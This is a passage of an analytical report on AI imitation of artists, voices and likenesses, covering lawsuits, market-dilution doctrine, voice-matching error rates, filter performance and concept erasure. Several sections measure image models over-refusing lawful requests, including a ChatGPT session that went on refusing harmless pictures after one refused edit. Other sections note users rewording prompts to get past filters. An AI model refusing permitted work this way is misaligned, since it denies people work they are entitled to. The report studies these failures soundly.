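Midjourney said these descriptions would give the artists a monopoly over whole genres. Orrick agreed that nobody can own "simple, cartoony drawings", but he let the artists try to prove that each combination of features identified one person. He acknowledged a leading treatise's statement that courts "have almost uniformly said no" to trademark protection for an artist's style. But he thought the older cases did not readily fit the artists' allegation that Midjourney's system worked as a database of each artist's look, which users could search by name.

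A win on trade dress would change the law more than a win on false endorsement, because it would restrict imitation even when nobody used the artist's name. It is also less likely. Orrick found the trade-dress claim plausible partly because Midjourney had published the artists' names, so an artist suing a company that had never mentioned her could rely less on his reasoning.

He also accepted, for the time being, that Midjourney could be responsible for pictures its users requested. The artists alleged that Midjourney controlled those pictures because it had built in a component that links names to images and had marketed artists' names as a key feature. That allegation would be harder to make against a developer that blocks names.

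Both trademark claims depend on what the public saw. In a June 2025 dispute over evidence, the court treated the contents of the training data as irrelevant to them, according to Midpage's *Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd* (2025). A company that had licensed every picture it trained on could therefore still face a false-endorsement claim if it advertised with artists' names.

A hearing on whether Judge Orrick can decide the case without a trial was scheduled for November 2026, then for February 2027. On 28 September 2026 he moved the hearing to 29 September 2027, more than four and a half years after the artists sued. He will also consider then whether the artists can represent a class. He wrote that he did not expect to grant more delays, and he has set no trial date, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026). By January 2026,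 McKernan was no longer among the eight plaintiffs named in the parties' *Joint Case Management Statement* (2026).

### Where the name appears

An artist has a much stronger claim over her name than over her style, but the strength of her claim over her name depends on who sees it. If the café owner prints the illustrator's name on the poster, customers may think she drew or approved it, and she could sue for false endorsement or under a state publicity statute. If Midjourney puts her name in a public list to attract subscribers, she has the claim that Orrick allowed.

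If the café owner types her name only into a private prompt and hangs the poster without it, customers never see the name and can't mistake it for an endorsement. If he describes her line, palette and lettering instead, he doesn't use her name at all. In both cases she would have to rely on copyright in particular pictures or on an uncertain claim to trade dress.

A filter that blocks artists' names in prompts targets the use of names that the law restricts least. A developer could avoid most of the risk of false endorsement by keeping those names out of its advertisements, menus and galleries while letting users type whatever they like. Blocking prompts makes more sense as a precaution against copyright suits over training, or as a courtesy to artists.

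### Market dilution

Style may matter more to the copyright claims than the basic rule suggests. The companies argue that copying pictures for training is fair use, an exception that allows some copying without permission. Courts consider the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original work, how much the copier took, and the effect on the market for the original.

Courts have usually limited the last of these factors to sales lost to something substantially similar to the original. *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3*, which the U.S. Copyright Office released in a preliminary version in May 2025, proposed a broader view. It argued that if thousands of AI-made romances went on sale, readers would buy fewer of the human-written romances the model learned from, even if none of the new books copied a sentence. The Office called this "market dilution" and said that material stylistically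 similar to the training works could also cause it. It acknowledged that the theory was "uncharted territory".

Under the Office's theory, a court deciding whether the earlier copying was fair would count imitations of a style against it. The Office did not propose making the imitations themselves illegal. Skadden's *Copyright Office Weighs In on AI Training and Fair Use* (2025), a law firm's summary, called the theory a broad reading, especially since the Office also accepted that copyright does not protect style as a separate element.

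The Office gave two reasons why a model differs from human artists, who also learn by looking at other people's work. First, people keep only imperfect impressions of what they have seen, while training makes perfect copies and produces a model that can create at "superhuman speed and scale". Second, people don't get their learning materials free either, and a student who copied every book in a library could not excuse it as education.

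The following month Judge Vince Chhabria adopted the dilution theory in *Kadrey v. Meta*, although he ruled against the thirteen authors who stood to benefit from it. They had sued Meta for training its Llama models on their books. Chhabria found Meta's use highly transformative, so the authors needed to win decisively on market harm, and they had offered no evidence of it, according to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026). He wrote that "indirect substitution is still substitution" and set out what future plaintiffs would have to show:

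- that the model can produce competing books, now or soon
- that those books compete in the same markets as the plaintiffs' books
- how many sales the plaintiffs lose, and whether the loss will grow
- how much smaller the loss would be if developers could not copy the plaintiffs' books.

The last point may be the hardest for an illustrator. If a model trained without her pictures could imitate her just as well from a description, copying them did not cause her loss.

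Critics reject the whole theory of market dilution. Public Knowledge's *The Fatal Failures of the Copyright Office's Report on AI* calls the idea that there can be too much creative work a "fringe theory". R Street Institute's *Market Dilution or Market Delusion* (2026) carries the heading "Competition Is Not Infringement".

The biggest dispute over dilution is now in the combined lawsuits by newspapers, publishers and authors against OpenAI and Microsoft. Outside groups have filed 56 briefs, at least 44 of which discuss dilution, according to Kang (2026) in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*. Creative workers' unions quoted an early OpenAI employee who predicted that genre novelists would worry about the company "substituting for them on Amazon". Kang's organisation, the Authors Alliance, calls dilution "ordinary competition" and warns that a rule made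 for AI would spread beyond it.

That warning is serious, because a human studio that copied reference pictures and then produced cheap work in the same style might face the same argument. But the critics' examples mostly show that selling a similar romance is lawful, which the Office accepts. They are less persuasive about whether a company should be able to copy without paying when it uses the copies to compete with the people whose work it copied.

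A recent appeals ruling helps the artists on a narrower point. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), the Third Circuit rejected a fair-use defence from a start-up that had copied Westlaw's summaries of legal points to train a rival search engine. It did so even though the engine showed users only passages from court opinions, which nobody owns. A developer can therefore be liable for copying during training even if the model's output copies nothing protected.

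But the court called it "an ordinary copyright case" and noted that Ross's engine did not generate new text. Ross had set out to replace Westlaw, while a general image model has many uses besides competing with illustrators. Lawyers expect to test the ruling in generative AI cases almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

### Do readers prefer the imitation?

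Chakrabarty and colleagues set out to collect some of the evidence missing from *Kadrey*. They recruited 28 writers from leading US creative-writing programmes and paid them $75 for each passage of up to 450 words imitating an assigned author. The 50 assigned authors included Margaret Atwood, Salman Rushdie and Han Kang. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions as the writers, with 20 sample excerpts, a description of the author's style and an outline of the passage's content.

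In a second condition, the researchers bought the complete works of 30 living authors and trained a separate version of GPT-4o on each author's work, leaving out the original passages that the writers and models were imitating.

Readers then compared a human passage with an AI passage without knowing which was which. They chose the passage closer to the author's style or, in a separate test, the better-written one. The readers were the same 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated members of the public. Together they made 10,920 judgments.

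| Readers | AI version | Chose AI for style | Chose AI for quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | Prompted only | 29% | 27% |
| General readers | Prompted only | 51% | 57% |
| Trained writers | Trained on the author | 74% | 58% |
| General readers | Trained on the author | 80% | 70% |

The shares for the specially trained models are the study's own estimates, and those for the prompted models are calculated from its odds ratios. The odds ratios sound more dramatic than the shares because they divide the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one. For the trained writers' judgments of style, a ratio of 8.16 corresponds to the 74% in the table.

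Training and running a model for one author cost a median of $81, whereas the writers would have charged $25,000 for a manuscript of 100,000 words. This comparison overstates the savings because the $81 excludes the work of turning raw passages into a coherent novel. An AI detector flagged 97% of the prompted passages as AI-generated, but only 3% of those from the specially trained models.

The study is good evidence that a cheap model can imitate a living author's manner better than a skilled writer can, at least over about a page. The models tested are now old, so current ones may do better. The study is weaker evidence of harm to the author. Readers compared a model's imitation with a writer's, so the results do not show that anyone would choose an AI imitation of Atwood over a new book by her. Readers also didn't know which passages came from AI, and they didn't have to pay. The study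 did not measure authors' sales or incomes, and it did not cover illustrators, whose clients may care more about price and speed than about a perfect match.

The artists in *Andersen* did allege a more direct harm, that DeviantArt's generator had released a flood of AI images that immediately began "drowning out" human artists on the site. They made this allegation in a contract claim, which Orrick dismissed because the site's terms did not promise to protect members from competition. He did not decide whether the artists had lost any work because of the images.

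Chakrabarty and colleagues recommend that courts treat training a general model on copyrighted books as fair use if the developer stops the model from imitating individual authors, except in parody. Training a model on one author's works in order to imitate that author would not be fair use. If courts agreed, refusing to imitate a style would become part of a developer's legal defence, even though the imitation would remain lawful. The researchers admit that users can often get around such refusals by rewording the prompt.

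### The living, the dead and the studios

Under its 2025 image policy, OpenAI refused to imitate the styles of individual living artists but allowed studio styles, including Ghibli's. Copyright law doesn't treat styles differently based on whether the artist is alive or whether the style belongs to a person or a studio, although it generally protects an artist's actual pictures for 70 years after death. A studio owns copyrights too, and its name is usually a trademark, so it could bring a false-endorsement claim at least as easily as an illustrator could. It might have a better trade dress claim if the public knows its look well.

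Harm is a better reason to treat living and dead artists differently. Only a living illustrator can lose a commission to a generator, though a dead illustrator's estate may lose licence fees. Harm does not justify allowing every studio style, because studios employ living artists who could also lose work. The best defence of treating studios differently from individual artists is that a freelance illustrator may depend entirely on one recognisable style, whereas a large studio also earns money from its characters and films.

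Blocking names may not protect the artists who need it most. Chhabria thought that AI books would do little damage to established authors with loyal readers, but could keep "the next Agatha Christie" from being noticed. If he is right, a name filter protects the wrong people, since hardly anyone types the name of an unknown illustrator. Chakrabarty and colleagues disagree, because their models could imitate famous authors whose value lies in a distinctive voice. Blocking the names of famous living artists makes sense if they are right, but the rule should cover prose as well. OpenAI has published such a rule only for images.

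### What would settle it

Orrick's hearing in September 2027 could settle whether advertising a generator with artists' names amounts to false endorsement, and whether trademark law can protect a style. A ruling on dilution may come sooner. ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog that tracks AI lawsuits, listed the last written arguments on fair use in the OpenAI case as due in October 2026. If the judge accepts the dilution argument and appeals courts agree, developers will have a strong legal reason to refuse imitations of living artists and authors. If the courts reject it, their remaining reasons will be mostly commercial and moral.

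Measuring harm to artists requires market data. Researchers could compare the commissions and prices of artists on Midjourney's list with those of similar artists left off it, before and after the generator became popular. The comparison would have to account for fame, since the names came from Wikipedia and a successful card game. If artists on the list lost no more work than the others, the case for blocking names would be weak, even if AI had reduced every artist's income. Researchers could also run an experiment in which readers know which book came from AI and pay for the one they choose. This would show whether the preferences that Chakrabarty and colleagues found hold when people buy books.

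## How often do refusals hit chance resemblance and lawful requests?

A developer that refuses to imitate artists or performers will sometimes block work that imitates nobody. This can happen by chance with voices, because many people sound alike. The best-known example is the dispute between OpenAI and Scarlett Johansson over Sky, one of ChatGPT's preset voices.

### The actress behind Sky

OpenAI's casting directors advertised for voice actors on 10 May 2023 and received more than 400 submissions in under a week, according to OpenAI's *How the voices for ChatGPT were chosen* (2024). The company chose five people and recorded them that summer. Sam Altman first spoke to Johansson about her becoming a sixth voice on 11 September, and she declined a week later. Sky and the other four voices appeared in ChatGPT on 25 September.

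The dispute began the following May. On 10 May, Altman asked Johansson to reconsider, and three days later OpenAI introduced GPT-4o with demonstrations that used Sky. Altman posted the word "her", the title of a 2013 film in which Johansson voices a computer operating system. Johansson said that Sky sounded "eerily similar" to her (Grantham-Philips, 2024), and OpenAI paused the voice on 19 May.

The Washington Post's *OpenAI didn’t copy Scarlett Johansson’s voice for ChatGPT, records show* supports the company's account. The casting notice asked for "warm, engaging (and) charismatic" voices. The actress's agent said OpenAI had never mentioned Johansson or the film, and brief recordings of the actress's first voice test sounded identical to Sky. This evidence doesn't rule out that OpenAI privately wanted someone like Johansson. According to NPR's *Voice analysis shows striking similarity between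 Scarlett Johansson and ChatGPT* (2024), OpenAI says Altman left the casting to its chief technology officer, Mira Murati, who said she hadn't known what Johansson sounded like.

NPR also asked a speech laboratory at Arizona State University to compare the voices. The researchers used several AI models to compare Sky with about 600 professional actresses, and Johansson's voice was more similar to Sky than 98% of the others were. Sky was slightly higher-pitched and more expressive, and Johansson was a little breathier, but their estimated vocal tract lengths were the same. Visar Berisha, who led the work, called the voices "similar but likely not identical".

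The 98% figure still leaves about a dozen actresses whose voices were at least as close to Sky's as Johansson's was. The models often ranked Anne Hathaway and Keri Russell above her. Listeners compared Johansson with Sky because Sky reminded them of her, so a high score was likely even if the resemblance was accidental. Another analyst found no match between the two voices, according to IT Brew's *Synthetic media expert finds no voice match between Scarlett Johansson’s real voice* (2024).

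### How matching works

A filter meant to prevent such disputes would have to make a similar comparison for every clip. A neural network first turns each recording into an embedding, a list of numbers that works like a position on a map. Recordings of the same person should land close together. The system then calculates how similar the new clip's embedding is to that of each protected voice. *VoxBlink2* (2024), a speaker-recognition benchmark, uses cosine similarity, which for embeddings a and b is

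(a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

The score is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have little in common. If the highest score is above a chosen threshold, the system reports a match. Face matching works the same way with pictures.

Suppose the filter's similarity threshold is 0.70, and Sky scores 0.72 against Johansson and 0.75 against Hathaway. The filter would block Sky and identify Hathaway as the person imitated. Raising the threshold to 0.80 would let Sky through, but it might also allow a real clone of Johansson that scored only 0.78 because of background music.

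A higher threshold therefore reduces false matches and increases misses. Researchers often summarise a system by its equal error rate, which *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge Evaluation Plan* (2024) defines as the error rate at the threshold where false matches and misses are equally common. That rate describes a comparison between two voices, but a filter has to search a whole list, and it blocks an innocent speaker whose voice wrongly matches any voice on it.

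### Why long lists cause trouble

Let f be the chance that an innocent voice falsely matches one protected voice, and let N be the number of protected voices. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match is

1 − (1 − f)^N

With 10,000 protected voices and a false-match rate of 1 in 10,000, the chance that a voice falsely matches at least one of them is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%. With a false-match rate of 1 in a million, it is about 1%.

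| Protected voices | False-match rate of 1 in 10,000 | False-match rate of 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.2% | 0.002% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | almost 100% | 63% |

Real comparisons aren't independent, because a voice that resembles Johansson's may also resemble Hathaway's and Russell's, while an unusual voice may resemble nobody's. For the same average number of false matches, fewer people would match any star, but those who did would match several. A publisher looking for a warm, unhurried narrator is likely to choose a kind of voice that several stars share.

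Even at the 1% false-match rate, most blocks could be mistaken. Suppose a speech generator makes a million clips a day, each in a different voice, and 100 of them imitate someone on the list of 10,000. If the filter catches 95 of the imitations and wrongly matches 1% of the other clips, it blocks about 10,000 clips by mistake, and fewer than 1 in 100 blocked clips would be an imitation.

Published error rates are much higher than 1 in 10,000. *Beyond EER* (September 2026), a study of methods for disguising voices, tested four speaker-recognition systems on undisguised speech and found equal error rates of 2.6% to 6.5% on most of the recordings. On a version of one test with roughly telephone-quality sound, the rates were 6.1% to 29.7%. At a false-match rate of 2.6%, checking against a list of even 100 protected voices would wrongly match about 93% of innocent voices.

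A developer could choose a much stricter threshold than the one behind those figures, but the system would then miss more matches. The developer would also have to allow for who is on the list. *Using the enrollment gallery as evidence* (2026) tested lists of 75 enrolled speakers. The system's identification rate ranged from 76% to 92%, depending on which 75 speakers the researchers had drawn. A correction based on how similar the enrolled speakers were to one another raised the average rate by three or four percentage points.

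Long lists cause the same problem for faces. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) describes a study in which the similarity scores of wrong matches rose as the list grew, while the scores of correct matches barely changed. A longer list is more likely to contain a lookalike. In another study, which used lists of 1,000 to 64,000 people, accuracy fell by about the same amount each time the list doubled.

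*50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (2025) cites India's identity database, which covers over 1.4 billion people, as a system where a small loss of accuracy affects millions. A consent register that anyone can join would grow toward that size. Free enrolment makes a register fairer to people without agents, but it also makes chance matches more common. ElevenLabs avoided much of this problem by limiting its first list of blocked voices to leading political candidates.

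### Faces that nobody named

Image filters also react to descriptions. *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (Hoag, Modas and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 image models for Sony AI in March 2026. Some prompts described celebrities without naming them. One described Daniel Craig as having a lean build, short dark hair, blue eyes and a strong jawline, which would fit many men.

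On average, the models refused about 6% of such descriptions of celebrities. Google's Nano Banana refused 39% of those limited to about 30 words. Amazon's Titan Image G2 refused 18% at that length and 39% of those limited to about 60 words. A language model wrote the descriptions, and some described the person as an actor or a celebrity, which may have triggered filters that an ordinary user's wording would not. Still, a novelist inventing a spy might type much the same words as someone trying to get a picture of Craig.

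Checking the finished picture isn't reliable either, at least with the models Hoag and colleagues tried. They compared 14 vision-language models, which analyse pictures and text together, as detectors of celebrities, fictional characters and logos. On 14,809 human-labelled images, the best model was right 67.7% of the time. Models in its family tended to report a famous subject where the human labels gave none. All 14 were openly available, so developers' own filters may do better.

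### What OpenAI measured

A request can be lawful and still break a developer's policy, so measurements of over-refusal miss some lawful requests. The table, from OpenAI's 2025 addendum on GPT-4o's image generator, gives results for outside testers' attacks, machine-written attacks and realistic requests.

| Test prompts | Forbidden output: filters alone | Forbidden output: with chat refusals | Wrongful refusals: filters alone | Wrongful refusals: with chat refusals |
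|---|---|---|---|---|
| Based on outside testers' attacks | 4.5% | 2.9% | 5.9% | 14.4% |
| Machine-written attacks | 3.1% | 2.5% | 10.1% | 17.0% |
| Realistic requests | 7.1% | 6.8% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

On realistic requests, the chat model's refusals barely changed either error rate. The drawback of adding them therefore looks small for ordinary users but large for people whose requests come close to a policy's limits. A cartoonist's request for a senator asleep on a heap of cheques probably resembles the professional testers' requests more than it resembles a request for a birthday card.

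At OpenAI's current 4 billion images a week, even a 0.7% rate of wrongful refusals would mean about 28 million of them a week, though the current system's rate may be higher or lower. The 2025 figures also cover every policy area, including violence and self-harm, so the rate for pictures of real people could be much higher or lower. OpenAI's two 2026 system cards for its image generators give no rate for wrongful refusals.

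The addendum does report one error that concerns real faces. At launch, OpenAI didn't let users edit photorealistic pictures of children, so it built a classifier to tell children from adults in uploaded images and tuned it to treat doubtful cases as children. In a test with 919 photorealistic images of adults, the classifier failed to label about 22% as adults. Some young-looking adults presumably couldn't edit their own photographs.

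### What outsiders measured

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *OVERT*, wrote 4,600 harmless prompts that looked as if they might break a rule, and tested five image systems on a sample of 1,800. The prompts included requests for a visual version of James Bond's driving record and a guide to using well-known characters in classroom writing exercises.

| System | Refused, individual privacy | Refused, copyright | Refused, all nine categories |
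|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT | 88% | 47% | 51.7% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro | 14.5% | 3% | 35.9% |
| Imagen 3 | 36% | 9.5% | 29.1% |
| DALL·E 3 through OpenAI's developer interface | 7.5% | 5.5% | 18.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 0% | 0.5% | 2% |

These rates are far higher than ordinary users would see, because the researchers discarded prompts that another model rarely refused. They are more useful for comparing systems. DALL·E 3 was almost three times as likely to refuse a prompt in ChatGPT as through the developer interface, so the choice of filters mattered more than what the underlying model could draw.

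Systems that refused more harmless prompts also tended to be safer on harmful ones. In the four systems other than ChatGPT, between 16.5% and 24.5% of the seemingly harmless copyright prompts led to pictures that AI judges classified as harmful.

Rewording a prompt can hide a refusal. When Cheng and colleagues had a language model reword harmless prompts about illegal activities, ChatGPT's refusal rate fell from 74% to 3%, but only 44% of the new prompts kept the original meaning. A system that swaps a requested picture for a safer one without telling the user will therefore have a low refusal rate, even though it doesn't produce what the user asked for.

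Newer models still differ greatly in how often they return an image. In *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), a September study of stereotypes in generated pictures, Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 21.2% of requests, compared with 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT Image 2. Nano Banana 2 refused 44% of the prompts about race. Some of these were neutral, such as one about the social and cultural outlook of Persian people, which it refused all three times. The prompts didn't ask for celebrities or artists' styles, so the results show only that a leading model can still refuse many harmless requests.

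Hoag and colleagues came closer to testing likeness. Amazon's two models and Runway's Gen-4 Image refused nearly every simple request for a named celebrity, such as "a depiction of" Daniel Craig. Stability AI's commercial models refused only about 1% of all prompts in the study. An ordinary portrait of an actor is usually lawful, so most of the celebrity refusals probably blocked lawful images. Whether they count as over-refusal depends on each company's rules.

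### Same rule, different answers

Users can adapt to a strict rule if the developer applies it predictably. OpenAI's rule barred images in the style of living artists but allowed studio styles. In March 2025, Business Insider tested three styles, according to a summary in Best of AI's *OpenAI cracked down on requests for Studio Ghibli-style images* (2025). ChatGPT refused Studio Ghibli and Andy Warhol, who died in 1987, but produced a picture in the style of Jeff Koons, who is alive. All three answers contradicted the rule.

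The test was very small, and each answer may have been partly due to chance, as The Decoder's mixed results with Ghibli requests suggest. But that randomness is itself a problem, because a café owner ordering a poster may conclude after one refusal that the style is forbidden, while someone more persistent would try again and get it.

A refusal can also affect later, unrelated requests. For *The Violation State*, DeVilling (2026) ran 40 conversations with ChatGPT on 14 November 2025. In 30 of them, DeVilling uploaded a watermarked photograph from a property listing and asked ChatGPT to remove the white text. ChatGPT refused. DeVilling then asked for a clean recreation of the room that didn't copy the photograph. ChatGPT refused this too, although it had sometimes suggested such a recreation itself in earlier trials.

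DeVilling then asked for four harmless pictures: a modern kitchen, a bedroom, a blue and gold pattern, and a coffee cup on a table. ChatGPT refused 116 of the 120 requests, including every coffee cup. It refused none of the 40 requests in the 10 conversations that began without the photograph. It still wrote a short computer program whenever asked, so the effect was limited to pictures. The block showed no sign of wearing off in up to nine minutes, but starting a new conversation removed it.

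The effect is too large to be chance, but the study covers one product on one day, and OpenAI may have fixed the fault since. DeVilling used a copyright request as the trigger and proposed testing celebrity likenesses later. If requests for those likenesses have the same effect, a marketer who was refused a picture of a famous actor with a shoe might then fail to get a picture of the shoe alone.

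### Who bears the errors

When OpenAI withdrew Sky, Johansson got the result she wanted and ChatGPT still had four voices, but the actress who had voiced Sky lost her place in the product. She told The Washington Post in a statement that the backlash at times "feels personal being that it's just my natural voice". OpenAI had promised to pay its voice actors for as long as their voices stayed in its products, so the pause may also have cost her income.

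A long list of protected voices would put more people in her position. Casting directors look for the warmth and charisma that also help make stars popular, so professional voice actors are probably more likely than most people to sound like someone famous. An actor can't easily change a natural voice to pass a filter. A developer could reduce this harm by keeping a second list of cleared voices, with proof of who recorded them, and checking it before blocking a match.

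A loose matching threshold blocks more lookalikes, while a strict one lets through more imitations of performers. Performers with unions and agents can complain publicly about an imitation that a filter missed, but a person whose clip or picture was blocked may not know what to complain about. Hoag and colleagues found that the commercial image services gave "content moderation" as the only reason, without showing whether a name, a description or the finished picture had caused the block. Developers are therefore likely to hear more about misses than about false matches, which would push them towards looser thresholds.

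Refusals also vary with the country and subject of the prompt. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026) found that DALL·E 3's refusals were concentrated in politics and were more common for prompts about non-Western countries. Imagen 3 refused nothing in the same test. In *CuRe* (2025), a benchmark of cultural subjects, DALL·E 3 produced 33.5% of the requested pictures of people, compared with at least 78% in every other category. A satirist in a country with a repressive government may therefore be less likely to get a political picture despite needing it more, although DALL·E 3 is now an old model.

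### The missing measurements

Developers could measure chance matches fairly easily. If a filter protects 10,000 voices, testing it with recordings of 300 other people produces three million comparisons. If none were a false match and the comparisons were independent, the developer could be about 95% confident that the false-match rate was below one in a million. The comparisons aren't independent, so a careful test would use several thousand people and report the results by age, sex and accent. It would also report how often the filter misses protected voices at the same threshold, since a developer can make either rate look good by letting the other rise.

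Lawful requests are harder to measure because someone has to decide which ones are lawful. A developer could take a random sample of real requests involving a person's likeness, a voice or an artist's style, with users' names removed. Reviewers who didn't know whether the model had refused would judge whether the policy allowed each request, and lawyers would judge whether it was lawful. Measuring a wrongful-refusal rate of about 0.7% to within 0.1 percentage points would take roughly 27,000 permitted requests.

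Published figures are too broad to show whether a current image generator wrongly refuses 1% or 40% of lawful caricatures. A sample for measuring wrongful refusals should include requests where the system made a different picture from the one requested, since a refusal count would miss them. Likeness, voice and style would each need a separate result, with satire and education counted separately within each.

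## Do refusals, filters and data exclusions prevent imitation?

Blocking some lawful pictures might be worthwhile if refusals stopped most harmful imitations. Filters on a large commercial generator stop most attempts to make forbidden pictures with that product. Leaving material out of the training data, or erasing people and styles from a finished model, protects less than it seems to. None of these measures stops someone who switches to a model without them.

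### What the filters catch

OpenAI reported in April that the prompt and image filters on Images 2.0 together caught 96.1% of the rule-breaking images in its test, but only 87.5% (406 of 464) in "thinking" mode. In both modes, just under 1% of all the images broke the rules and got past the filters, so thinking mode was no less safe. In that mode the model had already turned most forbidden requests into harmless pictures, which left the filters fewer rule-breaking images to catch, and those were probably harder to recognise. A catch rate is therefore misleading unless the developer also reports how many rule-breaking images the model produced.

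The September results for Images 2.5 come closer to measuring likeness. In the "other" category, which includes fabricated or compromising depictions of real people, OpenAI found that 1.64% of prompts to its Sunburst model still produced a forbidden picture that the user would have seen. The rate was 1.53% for Flare, the other model in the release, and 2.08% for Images 2.0, but the differences were not statistically significant. Because the category also covers other subjects, the rate for real people alone could be well above or below 1.64%.

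Even if a filter rarely fails on a single prompt, a persistent user may get past it. If every attempt had an independent 1.64% chance of success, a user would have a 15% chance of getting at least one forbidden picture in 10 attempts and a 56% chance in 50. Real attempts aren't independent. A filter that blocks one version of a request will often block the next, though some users learn from their failures.

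OpenAI wrote the test prompts itself and warned that its automated labels may contain errors. This matters particularly for likeness, because if neither the filter nor the automated grader recognises a regional broadcaster, the test will count a convincing fake of her as a safe picture. The tests measured breaches of OpenAI's policies, so they do not show how often the system imitates a living illustrator's style. They also cover only pictures, so they would not have measured the copying of a voice, as in the Sora clips of Bryan Cranston.

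### How many pictures a model needs

Data exclusion works best if a model has to see a person or a style many times before it can reproduce either. In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) estimated the number of pictures required, which they call the imitation threshold.

The researchers used three existing versions of Stable Diffusion because its training data is public. The most direct method would be to train the same model repeatedly with different numbers of pictures of one person, but they estimated that this would cost about $10 million for a single well-photographed subject. They chose 400 celebrities, 400 politicians, 400 classical art styles and 400 modern ones, and estimated how many pictures of each the training data contained. They then generated 1,000 images for each name and used face-matching and style-matching models to compare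 them with the real pictures. They sorted the names by number of training pictures and looked for the point where the similarity scores jumped.

| Model | Celebrities | Politicians | Classical styles | Modern styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.5 | 364 | 234 | 112 | 198 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 527 | 369 | 185 | 241 |

People mostly agreed with these estimates. Fifteen participants rated generated pictures of 40 celebrities, and their ratings matched the threshold's prediction in 82.5% of cases. An art expert's ratings of 20 styles matched the prediction in 95% of cases.

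The thresholds suggest that a developer doesn't have to remove every picture of a person, but may still have to remove a very large number. The actress Thandiwe Newton seemed to be an exception, because the model drew her fairly well from only 172 pictures. The researchers then found another 12,177 captioned "Thandie Newton", her earlier name. To bring her total below the celebrity threshold of 364, a developer would have to find and remove about 97% of the pictures captioned with either spelling.

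A private person, such as a classmate, probably already appears in far fewer than 200 training pictures, so excluding those pictures would do little to protect her.

These thresholds are averages for old models, and Verma and colleagues had to assume that every picture of a person is equally useful for training. Their results show that this is only roughly true. The training data contained 706 pictures of Cacee Cobb, but she was alone in only six, and the model drew her poorly. The thresholds also apply only to a model's original training. Someone who trains a finished model further on chosen pictures may need far fewer.

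### Teaching style to a model that had hardly seen art

*Opt-In Art* (Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2024) tested how few artworks a model needs to imitate a style. The researchers removed images containing paintings, drawings or similar art from a large photograph collection, first by searching the captions and then by analysing the images, which left about 9 million. They checked 10,000 images by hand and found some art in 72, compared with 315 before filtering. They also used a text encoder trained only on text, because the usual one had been trained on images as well.

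The researchers trained an image model on this collection, then trained a small add-on for each of 17 artists using between 9 and 50 of the artist's paintings, about 22 on average. In a study with 42 participants, 76.2% of choices favoured the new model's imitations over those that Stable Diffusion 1.4 made from the artist's name. Wide exposure to art still helped. When the researchers used a stronger imitation technique with Stable Diffusion, participants chose the new model's imitations only 31.5% of the time. They chose the new model's imitations over real paintings 17.5% of the time.

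The experiment supports one part of the case for consent, since a developer could leave out the work of every artist who had not agreed and still offer the styles of those who had. But it also shows that an artist gains little by withholding her work, because anyone with a couple of dozen of her pictures could teach such a model her style. Ren and colleagues conclude that restricting training data may not be enough to protect styles. Music may have the same problem, if the musicians suing Suno are right that its model trained on licensed data still imitates them.

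### Erasing a person from a finished model

A developer that has already trained a model can try concept erasure instead. An image generator turns the words of a prompt into lists of numbers that guide the image. Erasure changes how the model handles those numbers, so that the name "Bruce Lee" no longer steers it towards his face. Some methods adjust the model, while others change the numbers as it generates the image.

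One approach, in simplified form, treats the person as a direction c among those numbers. If the prompt contributes v, the method replaces it with

v − ((v · c) / (c · c)) c

This is v without the part that points towards the person. But faces have a lot in common. If the numbers for Tom Cruise also point partly in Bruce Lee's direction, a method that removes Lee will remove some of Cruise as well.

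*Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) measured this damage for an earlier method, AdaVD, and a new one, CARE, which tries to separate a person's own features from the structure that all faces share. The table shows how much pictures of four other people changed after each method erased Lee. A score of 0 would mean no change.

| Person who should stay the same | AdaVD | CARE |
|---|---|---|
| Tom Cruise | 13.11 | 5.89 |
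| Marilyn Monroe | 6.68 | 3.29 |
| Anne Hathaway | 6.39 | 5.07 |
| Melania Trump | 5.08 | 4.37 |

CARE also erased Lee more thoroughly than AdaVD did. Its pictures scored 18.42 for how well they matched his name, while AdaVD's scored 20.67.

Other papers report similar progress. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) removed 100 celebrities at once in 4.3 seconds on one processor, with little reported damage to the model's depictions of other people. *GrOCE* (2025) reduced Van Gogh's score to 23.28, from about 29 in an unaltered Stable Diffusion model, and measured no change in the styles of Picasso, Monet and Caravaggio. *Where Concept Erasure Should Occur* (2026) extended the technique to video. When it removed Andy Warhol's style, the model's output looked generic or photorealistic instead.

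These success rates are hard to interpret because the matching score is a poor test of resemblance. It comes from a general-purpose model that compares pictures with text. Verma and colleagues avoided such models because the models can't reliably tell apart two people's faces or two artists' styles. A lower score for Lee therefore doesn't show that his fans would fail to recognise him. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) tested style more directly, by checking whether GPT-5 still recognised the artist. Its main test cases were Van Gogh and Kelly McKernan, one of the original *Andersen* plaintiffs.

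*From Concept Erasure to Style Purification* (2026) notes in its review of earlier studies that erasure can also damage styles and people that nobody meant to remove. A consent register that anyone can join could hold far more than a hundred names, and each added name could affect more lookalikes. Erasing a senator would block lawful caricatures of her as well as forged photographs, just as a filter on her name would.

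Erasure is probably least durable in a model that users can download. Ren and colleagues taught new styles to a model that had seen hardly any art, so a determined user could presumably reteach an erased style in much the same way.

### Grok's sexualised images

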